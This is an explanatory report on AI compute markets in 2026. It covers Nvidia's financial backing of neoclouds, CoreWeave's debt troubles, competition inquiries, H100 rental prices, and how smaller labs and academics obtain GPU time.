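Nvidia has used its own finances to back neoclouds. By its July 2026 quarter, it had disclosed up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments to support new data centers, and it had invested or agreed to invest over $7 billion directly in AI clouds. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* gives the combined total, and Parekh (2026) summarises that article in *AI: Nvidia's $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net*.

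Nvidia's investments help cover the part of a project that banks won't finance. In other deals, Nvidia promises to pay the landlord if a neocloud defaults on its lease, or to buy computing capacity that the neocloud doesn't sell. The $164.5 billion is the most Nvidia could owe under these promises, and Nvidia will owe little or nothing if the neoclouds do well. For comparison, its profit was $64.9 billion in the October quarter alone.

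The largest guarantee by far came in August 2026, when Nvidia agreed to back $105 billion for an OpenAI data center in Ohio and OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment there, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). That promise closes a huge site to AMD's chips and Google's TPUs, however good or cheap they become.

In November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and then also its interim chief executive, said the Ohio guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way. These conditions make the guarantee safer for Nvidia but less useful to a weak borrower, who needs help getting the financing.

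Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, argues that stricter terms could hurt Nvidia because neoclouds, unlike the hyperscalers, don't design competing chips. The argument makes sense, but there is little evidence for it so far. The smaller customers' share of Nvidia's data center sales fell by about one percentage point in the October quarter, and Kress gave her explanation after that quarter ended.

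Nvidia may also influence who can rent the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* covers a report that Nvidia told cloud providers in its support program to lease only to customers it had approved. Nvidia denied pausing the program. If the report is right, some neoclouds independent of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon can't fully choose their own customers.

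### The October 2026 sell-off

Worries about neocloud debt became acute in mid-October, when the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya posted a chart showing that the yield on a $1.25 billion batch of CoreWeave bonds had briefly passed 15%. A bond's yield rises when its price falls, so investors were demanding nearly twice CoreWeave's average interest rate to hold its debt. The next day, CoreWeave's shares fell by more than 15.5% and Oracle's by 8.8% (Deutscher 2026, *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns*).

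Intrator told employees that the market was acting irrationally and that CoreWeave's signed contracts more than covered its debts. Those contracts were worth $104 billion in June and $132.5 billion by the end of September. They are good evidence of demand, but CoreWeave can't collect most of the money until it builds the data centers, and it needs financing to build them.

The problem went beyond one company. Global borrowing for AI projects had fallen from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to an earlier issue of Parekh's newsletter. Nebius took a 364-day loan while it waited for the market for riskier corporate bonds to reopen, as Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026) explains. Nvidia was in talks to support the Australian cloud company Firmus after its public share offering failed, according to Dina's *Huang: neocloud demand is 'off the charts'* (2026).

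In November, CoreWeave ruled out new unsecured borrowing by the parent company through 2027 at current yields. It plans to rely on loans tied to contracts, customer prepayments, supplier financing and its own cash. *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) quotes an analyst who called the company "a structurally challenged business". A delayed building or a broken contract could leave CoreWeave without the cash for a payment, which is a more likely danger than running out of customers soon.

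### What a failure would do to ownership

If a neocloud failed, its chips would keep their value only if someone kept running them. Lenders could take over the chips they hold as security, but banks don't want to operate data centers, so they would look for a buyer or a new operator. Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, expects companies with strong credit and their own power supply to buy most of the failed neoclouds' assets at a discount. He thinks sites with working power connections would be worth more than the ageing chips inside them.

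Elon Musk made a similar prediction in October, writing that more than 200 neoclouds faced "death and consolidation". Musk has a stake in the outcome, since SpaceX competes with neoclouds and could buy the assets of those that fail. His prediction also depends on old chips continuing to get cheaper to rent, but CoreWeave charged more for them in the third quarter than in the second.

The effect on concentration would depend on the buyer. When companies with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by:

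(*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*² = 2*ab*

If Microsoft had bought all of CoreWeave's chips at the end of 2025, the index would have risen by 2 × 17 × 4.25, or about 145 points, to just over 1,420, and the four largest owners' share would have gone from about 66% to 70%. If xAI had bought them instead, the index would have risen by only 23 points and the four owners' share wouldn't have changed. The index would rise more, by around 300 points, if the four bought half of the chips that belong to unnamed owners, each in proportion to what it already has. The share outside the four would then fall from 34% to 26%.

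If a cluster were sold, its users would change more slowly than its owner. A buyer would want to keep Microsoft's or OpenAI's contract, because the rent is the main reason to buy the cluster, so those customers could keep using the chips for years. Smaller customers on short contracts would have less protection, because the new owner could decline to renew.

The larger loss might come from chips that neoclouds never buy. At the end of September, CoreWeave was running well under half of the power it had contracts for. If it couldn't finance the equipment for the rest, companies with more cash could take over those sites and fill them. The share held outside the four would then shrink even if no neocloud went bankrupt.

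### What competition authorities found

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the cloud market for almost two years. In its final decision, in July 2025, it found that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30–40% of UK customers' spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. The CMA blamed fees for moving data out, technical differences between clouds, and Microsoft's higher prices for some of its software when customers ran it on a rival's cloud.

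The inquiry group recommended that, early in 2026, the CMA consider using new powers to impose special rules on Amazon and Microsoft. Microsoft objected that the decision ignored how quickly AI was changing the market and that Google should have been included. Amazon objected that competition was already strong.

Microsoft's objection is somewhat persuasive for AI chips, because the inquiry measured all cloud infrastructure, including ordinary storage and processors. A company that has kept its records on Amazon's cloud for ten years can't move them easily, but an AI developer that spends three months training a model can more easily train the next one with another supplier, if that supplier has chips available.

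In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, using documents the FTC had ordered the companies to provide. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion. In return they received shares in revenue or profits and, in some cases, rights to be consulted or to limit the developer's dealings with others. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud.

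FTC staff warned that such terms could make it costly for developers to switch and could give cloud companies sensitive information about a competitor. The study didn't conclude that anyone had broken the law. Microsoft replied that its partnership had helped create one of the world's most successful AI startups and had encouraged investment across the industry. The CMA examined the same partnerships as possible mergers and decided that none qualified for a full investigation.

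The contracts signed since then suggest that the developers weren't as tied to their partners as the FTC staff feared. OpenAI began renting from both Google and Amazon in 2025, and signed another deal with Amazon in February 2026. In April it renegotiated its agreement with Microsoft and gave up its share of the revenue from OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts. Anthropic rented capacity from SpaceX, a direct competitor. But both developers had very large revenues and investors eager to fund them, so their experience is weak evidence that a smaller company could do the same.

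Both inquiries also came before most of Nvidia's guarantees. The FTC study examined cloud companies that invest in developers and get the money back as rent. Nvidia's agreement in Ohio is similar but one step earlier in the supply chain: Nvidia supports a data center that must then buy its equipment. Nvidia supplies most of the compute outside the four largest owners, so its conditions could limit the independence of companies outside that group at least as much as anything Microsoft or Amazon has asked for.

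## What prices, allocations and surveys show about access for smaller labs

A university group or startup that needs between one and eight H100s can usually rent them from a neocloud for about half of what a large cloud provider charges. That price advantage mostly disappears for clusters of several hundred connected chips, and in early 2026 few suppliers had any to offer. Public programmes give researchers free computing time, but usually far less than it takes to train a large model.

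### Prices fell until late 2025, then rose

Renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. The firm surveys more than 100 cloud companies and customers every month and checks their answers against actual deals. These figures are better evidence than posted prices because most rentals, by value, are privately negotiated contracts of six months or longer.

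SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a longer price history. The ranges below cover the middle half of its prices, in dollars per H100 per hour. "On demand" means renting by the hour without a commitment.

| Period | One-year contract | On demand |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | 2.50–3.10 | – |
| January–March 2025 | 1.80–2.10 | 2.70–3.00 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 2.20–3.00 |
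| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 2.20–3.00 |
| February 2026 | 1.80–2.35 | sold out |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | sold out |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | sold out |

Until late 2025, cloud companies had spare chips and competed on price, and most observers expected H100 rents to keep falling as Blackwells arrived. Then AI agents, image and video generators and open-weight models all needed more computing at once. Memory prices also jumped, which made new servers so expensive that some operators delayed or dropped their plans. Blackwell rents rose even faster than H100 rents. Tunguz reports that a rental index for the B200 rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour over six weeks in spring 2026.

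Not every measure showed the start of this shortage. SemiAnalysis also publishes a composite index that combines its contract survey with prices from clouds and marketplaces and gives extra weight to the largest clouds. The index stayed between $2.80 and $2.83 from November 2025 to March 2026, while the one-year contract price rose by more than a third. SemiAnalysis also finds that posted prices often change only after contract prices do.

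By October, list prices had caught up. Lambda's price for an H100 in an eight-chip machine was $3.99 an hour, up from $2.99 in 2025, and the price at Runpod, another cloud that specialises in GPUs, had risen from $3.29 to $3.99 in about two months, according to IntuitionLabs. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in the middle of that month neocloud customers were paying an average of $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The article doesn't name the index behind either figure, but both are plausible next to the other prices.

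### The same chip at different clouds

A single H100 is cheaper to rent from a specialist cloud than from Microsoft or Amazon. *AquiLLM* (2026), a paper about a system that answers scientists' questions from research documents, compared price lists in September 2026. Specialist clouds such as Runpod charged about $2 to $3.50 an hour, and Microsoft and Amazon charged about $7 to $11. Running one H100 for a year would therefore cost $18,000–31,000 at a specialist cloud and $61,000–96,000 at Microsoft or Amazon. For a research group with a small grant, that difference could decide whether a project goes ahead.

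Prices also vary a lot among the large clouds. *Spotlight* (2026) collected H100 prices at Amazon, Google and Microsoft in June and found a range of $6.88 to $12.29 an hour, with an average of $10.08.

CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, charges more than Amazon for an H100 on demand, so a lab can't assume that a neocloud will be cheaper. CoreWeave's *Cloud Pricing* listed eight H100s at $64.56 an hour in December 2026, or $8.07 each. Earlier in the year the price per chip was $6.16, according to *CoreWeave GPU Pricing 2026*, a blog post by Spheron, a competitor. Most of CoreWeave's customers have long contracts and don't pay these rates, but a small lab that wants chips for a week would have to.

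The price per chip also depends on the size of the order. In October, Lambda's *AI cloud pricing* listed a connected cluster of 64 H100s at $5.85 per chip per hour, nearly 50% more than a chip in a single eight-chip machine. Training a model across many machines requires a fast network between them, and Lambda has to keep the whole cluster free for one customer. Amazon was charging $5.97 that month for H100s that customers reserve and pay for in advance. Lambda was therefore over 40% cheaper than Amazon for eight chips on demand, but only 2% cheaper for a reserved group of 64 and slightly more expensive for a group of 16.

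Both kinds of supplier sell cheaper "spot" capacity, which they can take back at short notice when another customer will pay more. In *Spotlight*'s June prices, spot H100s at the three large clouds averaged $2.87 an hour, less than a third of the full price, and CoreWeave charged $2.78 in December. Spot chips are much better suited to work that can stop and restart easily, such as testing a finished model on thousands of separate questions, than to a long training run, where losing one machine can halt all the others.

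### Minimum terms and waiting times

A price list doesn't show whether any chips are available. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half of the providers it asked had sold out. Most said no Hopper chips were coming off contract. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. CoreWeave's finance chief told investors early in the year that its 2026 capacity was "largely sold out", according to Spheron.

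Getting GPUs from the large clouds wasn't much easier. InfoQ (2026) quotes an Amazon cloud customer who wrote on Reddit that the biggest GPU machines were hardly ever available on demand. One person's complaint is weak evidence, but it fits what SemiAnalysis found.

Cloud companies used the shortage to get better terms. The large neoclouds prefer contracts of at least a year and want about 25% upfront for most terms longer than about a month. Some no longer rent out single machines. According to a statement on Webull, apparently from its management, Nebius signs its core cloud customers for one to three years and can choose "when to sell capacity, to whom, under what terms".

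Customers who sign for several years and rent a whole site pay much less. Euronext reported in August that Nebius was signing deals worth more than $20 million a year per megawatt. At 2,080 to 2,900 watts per Blackwell chip, the range across CoreWeave's and Oracle's sites, that is roughly $4.75 to $6.60 an hour per chip. Lambda charged $8.87 to $9.86 an hour for a B200 in a short-term cluster. Smaller customers therefore paid perhaps 50–100% more for similar hardware, though some of the difference covers the risk that Lambda's cluster sits idle between customers.

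The leading developers have been renewing their H100 contracts, sometimes for four years, instead of giving the chips back. This leaves fewer older chips for small labs, which would normally be their best option because the leading developers want the newest hardware. SemiAnalysis has also heard of customers dividing up their clusters and subletting the parts, which gives small labs another source, though the original customer presumably charges a markup.

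Capacity Blocks from Amazon, one of the four largest owners, are the best option in these sources for a lab that needs a cluster briefly. A customer can reserve up to 64 machines with eight chips each for days or weeks, starting up to eight weeks ahead, according to *Capacity Blocks for ML* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. This requires no negotiation or year-long commitment, but the customer pays in full in advance and can't cancel. Not every region offers blocks of 64 machines, and a reservation is possible only if Amazon has enough machines free on those dates.

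The price of an H100 through Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML rose 52%, from $3.93 per hour in March 2025 to $5.97 in October 2026. The earlier figure is calculated from a worked example in AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*.

### What 512 H100s for a month would cost

Running 512 H100s for 30 days takes 368,640 GPU-hours. If the chips reach 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, a fairly good result, they perform about 5 × 10²³ operations. Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, that it learns from. A month on this cluster could therefore train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 11 trillion tokens, which is a serious project for a university or a new company. OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 could have done the same work in about 13 minutes.

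| Supplier and terms | Price per H100 per hour | Cost of the month |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, April 2026 (one month's share) | $2.40 | $0.88 million |
| Completed neocloud rentals, October 2026 | $2.74 | $1.01 million |
| CoreWeave, spot, December 2026 | $2.78 | $1.02 million |
| Lambda, cluster for at least two weeks, October 2026 | $5.54 | $2.04 million |
| Amazon, Capacity Block, October 2026 | $5.97 | $2.20 million |
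| Amazon, on demand, October 2026 | $6.88 | $2.54 million |
| CoreWeave, on demand, December 2026 | $8.07 | $2.97 million |
| Average of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, on demand, June 2026 | $10.08 | $3.72 million |

The cheapest rows are the least useful to a small lab. To get the one-year price, the lab would have to rent the cluster for a full year, for about $10.8 million. The usual 25% advance payment would be $2.7 million, more than a single month costs on demand at Amazon. The $2.74 average gives more weight to high-volume rentals, so it may reflect discounts that a new customer wouldn't get. A supplier is also unlikely to have 512 spot chips free for a whole month.

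A realistic price is therefore about $2 million, and the choice between Lambda and Amazon changes it by only 7%. Lambda's H100 price list stops at 256 chips, so the table assumes the same price per chip for 512. A lab also has to pay for testing its data and settings before the final run, and for runs that fail.

Newer chips could reduce the cost. About 205 Blackwell B200s match the combined rated speed of 512 H100s, and at Lambda's price of $9.36 per GPU-hour they would cost $1.4 million for the month. The saving of about a third depends on whether the lab's software uses the B200s efficiently.

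### Free time from public programmes

The best-documented public programme is the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the National Science Foundation (NSF). It began as a pilot in 2024 and has supported more than 800 research projects, according to NSF. Researchers and teachers apply for time on particular supercomputers, cloud credits or access to AI models. Reviewers consider proposals monthly, according to Granted AI, a site that republishes funding calls. Successful applicants get the time free, but the call is for projects that advance AI research, so it is of little use to a startup training a commercial product.

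Demand for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) exceeded supply from the beginning. NSF announced the first 35 projects in 2024, and its director at the time, Sethuraman Panchanathan, said reviewers had approved 50 but there weren't enough resources for all of them, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. These figures cover one early round, so they don't show NAIRR's current acceptance rate.

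The size of a typical award is hard to establish, but NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* gives one example. David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, received 5,000 hours on the Lonestar supercomputer in Texas. Each hour may cover a whole server, but even with eight GPUs per server, the award would total 40,000 GPU-hours, about a ninth of the 512-chip example. Reviewers also probably treat a Nobel laureate better than some other applicants.

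NAIRR depends partly on companies that small labs might hope to avoid, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. More than 20 other private partners also contribute. In 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a center to run the programme, according to the San Diego supercomputing center that will lead it (SDSC, 2026). The money is for coordination, a website, training and support. If it all went to renting H100s at $2.74 an hour, it would cover fewer than 300 for the five years.

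American academics can also get time through ACCESS, an older programme for scientific computing. The astronomy group that used *AquiLLM* ran it on one H100 through ACCESS. Each hour used 128 "service units", so a full year would use 1.1 million. Rates differ between machines, so it is difficult to add up awards or compare them with a rental price.

Britain and the EU also give out time on public machines. The UK's AI Research Resource, which includes Isambard-AI, mainly serves British researchers. The EU's AI factories, centers built around public supercomputers such as JUPITER, are open to startups and small companies as well as academics. The size of the machines limits how much time each program can give. Running nonstop, Isambard-AI's 5,400 chips would provide 3.9 million GPU-hours in 30 days. A project using 512 chips for that whole period would take up nearly a tenth of Isambard-AI's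 capacity, compared with 2% of JUPITER's. If a hundred projects shared Isambard-AI equally, each would get about 39,000 GPU-hours.

India's subsidies for time on private clouds make chips cheaper to use but don't immediately increase the supply. When nearly all chips are rented out, cloud companies may raise their prices and keep some of the subsidy, unless the government fixes the price or requires them to set chips aside.

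### What academics have

Surveys of researchers are older and more limited than the price data. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers, in which a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. With four H100s, the job in the 512-chip example would take ten and a half years.

That survey came before both the low prices of 2025 and the shortage of 2026, so it is out of date. People who feel short of computing power may also have been more likely to answer. But the second figure is probably more important for access, because a researcher with no cloud budget gains nothing when an H100 costs $3 an hour instead of $7.

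The same article cites figures showing that companies produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024 and that Epoch AI found none from academia. Lack of computing power must be part of the reason, but universities also pay less, have fewer engineers and reward publications more than products, and more chips wouldn't change that.

Some evidence suggests that research can matter without much hardware. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) studied papers from leading conferences on language processing and found that having more computing resources did not guarantee more impact. However, it measured resources only roughly, by multiplying the number of GPUs in the largest set each paper mentioned by their peak speed, so an hour on eight H100s counted the same as three months. Of 240 papers checked that named their GPUs, only 92 gave any sign of how much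 computing they had used.

A more basic problem is that the study could only include papers that exist. Researchers with four GPUs choose questions they can answer with four GPUs, and some of the resulting papers become influential. The projects they gave up or never considered aren't in the data. So the result is good news for a student with a clever idea and a small budget, but it doesn't show that a bigger budget would have made no difference.

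### Work that needs few chips or none

Many labs don't need 512 chips, because open-weight models let them start from a model that someone else spent millions of dollars training. The astronomers' system needed a single H100. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) runs a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on second-hand GPUs that cost $60 each, and puts the price of a new server with eight B200s at $600,000. Old chips use more electricity for the same work and take skill to keep running, but a department with a technician to maintain them could afford them.

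Compressed models reduce the need for computing power further because they use less memory and processing than the originals. According to NSF, doctoral students at the University of Utah have used NAIRR time to test how accurate and trustworthy models remain after compression.

Hosted models run on the developer's computers, so users need no chips of their own. A historian who wants to transcribe 10,000 letters, or a startup that sells a tool for lawyers, can pay for each request. Heavy use gets expensive. SemiAnalysis, a fairly small company, used billions of tokens in one week in early 2026 at about $5 per million, or $5,000 per billion. Renting an H100 for a week at $3 an hour costs about $500, though an open-weight model running on it may not be as good.

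These options help much less when the research is about training itself. To find out whether a different mixture of training data makes a model more honest, a lab has to train several models from scratch and compare them. It can do that with small models, but it has to guess whether the result holds for large ones. A hosted model doesn't help, because the user can't change its training data or inspect its internal workings. The developer can also withdraw the model, and then nobody outside can repeat experiments that used it.

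Adapting an existing model falls in between. Small adjustments to an open-weight model can be made with a few GPUs in a day. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and being scored, can take far more. *Spotlight* describes a way to do some of it for image generators on cheap spot chips.

The replies are right about most users, but not about some of the most interesting research. A national average of "GPUs per researcher" would not show this difference, since four more GPUs might transform one group's work and make no difference to another's.

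### Would a larger pool improve access?

The price history doesn't show that small labs do better when companies outside Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon own more of the world's compute. Between early 2024 and the end of 2025, the share held outside the five hyperscalers shrank, yet the price of an H100 on a one-year contract fell by more than a third. In 2026, neoclouds such as CoreWeave grew very quickly, and prices rose.

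This doesn't mean that neoclouds make chips more expensive. The total supply of chips kept growing, the H100 was getting older, and demand jumped in early 2026. Any of these could easily have affected prices more than a change of a few percentage points in who owns the hardware. Prices might have risen even more in 2026 if the neoclouds had built less.

One episode suggests that competition helps. In June 2025 Amazon cut its on-demand price for H100 machines by up to 45%, according to AWS's *Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances* (2025). The current price of $6.88 implies that an H100 cost around $12 before the cut. Neoclouds were charging much less, and Amazon probably took their prices into account. But its announcement isn't evidence of its motives, and chips were also easier to get in 2025. When chips became scarce, Amazon raised its reservation prices, and neoclouds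 raised theirs too.

Prices are also limited as evidence about access because they come from customers who got chips or from suppliers' offers. A lab that asked six clouds for 64 GPUs and gave up doesn't appear in any price index. Records of refused requests and waiting times, separated by customer size, would be much more informative. Researchers could use them to check whether small customers' waits get shorter after a neocloud opens a large data center nearby, compared with the waits of similar customers elsewhere.

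How owners divide up their chips probably matters more than which companies own them. CoreWeave was running roughly 1.5 million H100e in September 2026. If it reserved 1% of that for short rentals, 29 labs could each use the equivalent of 512 H100s at the same time.
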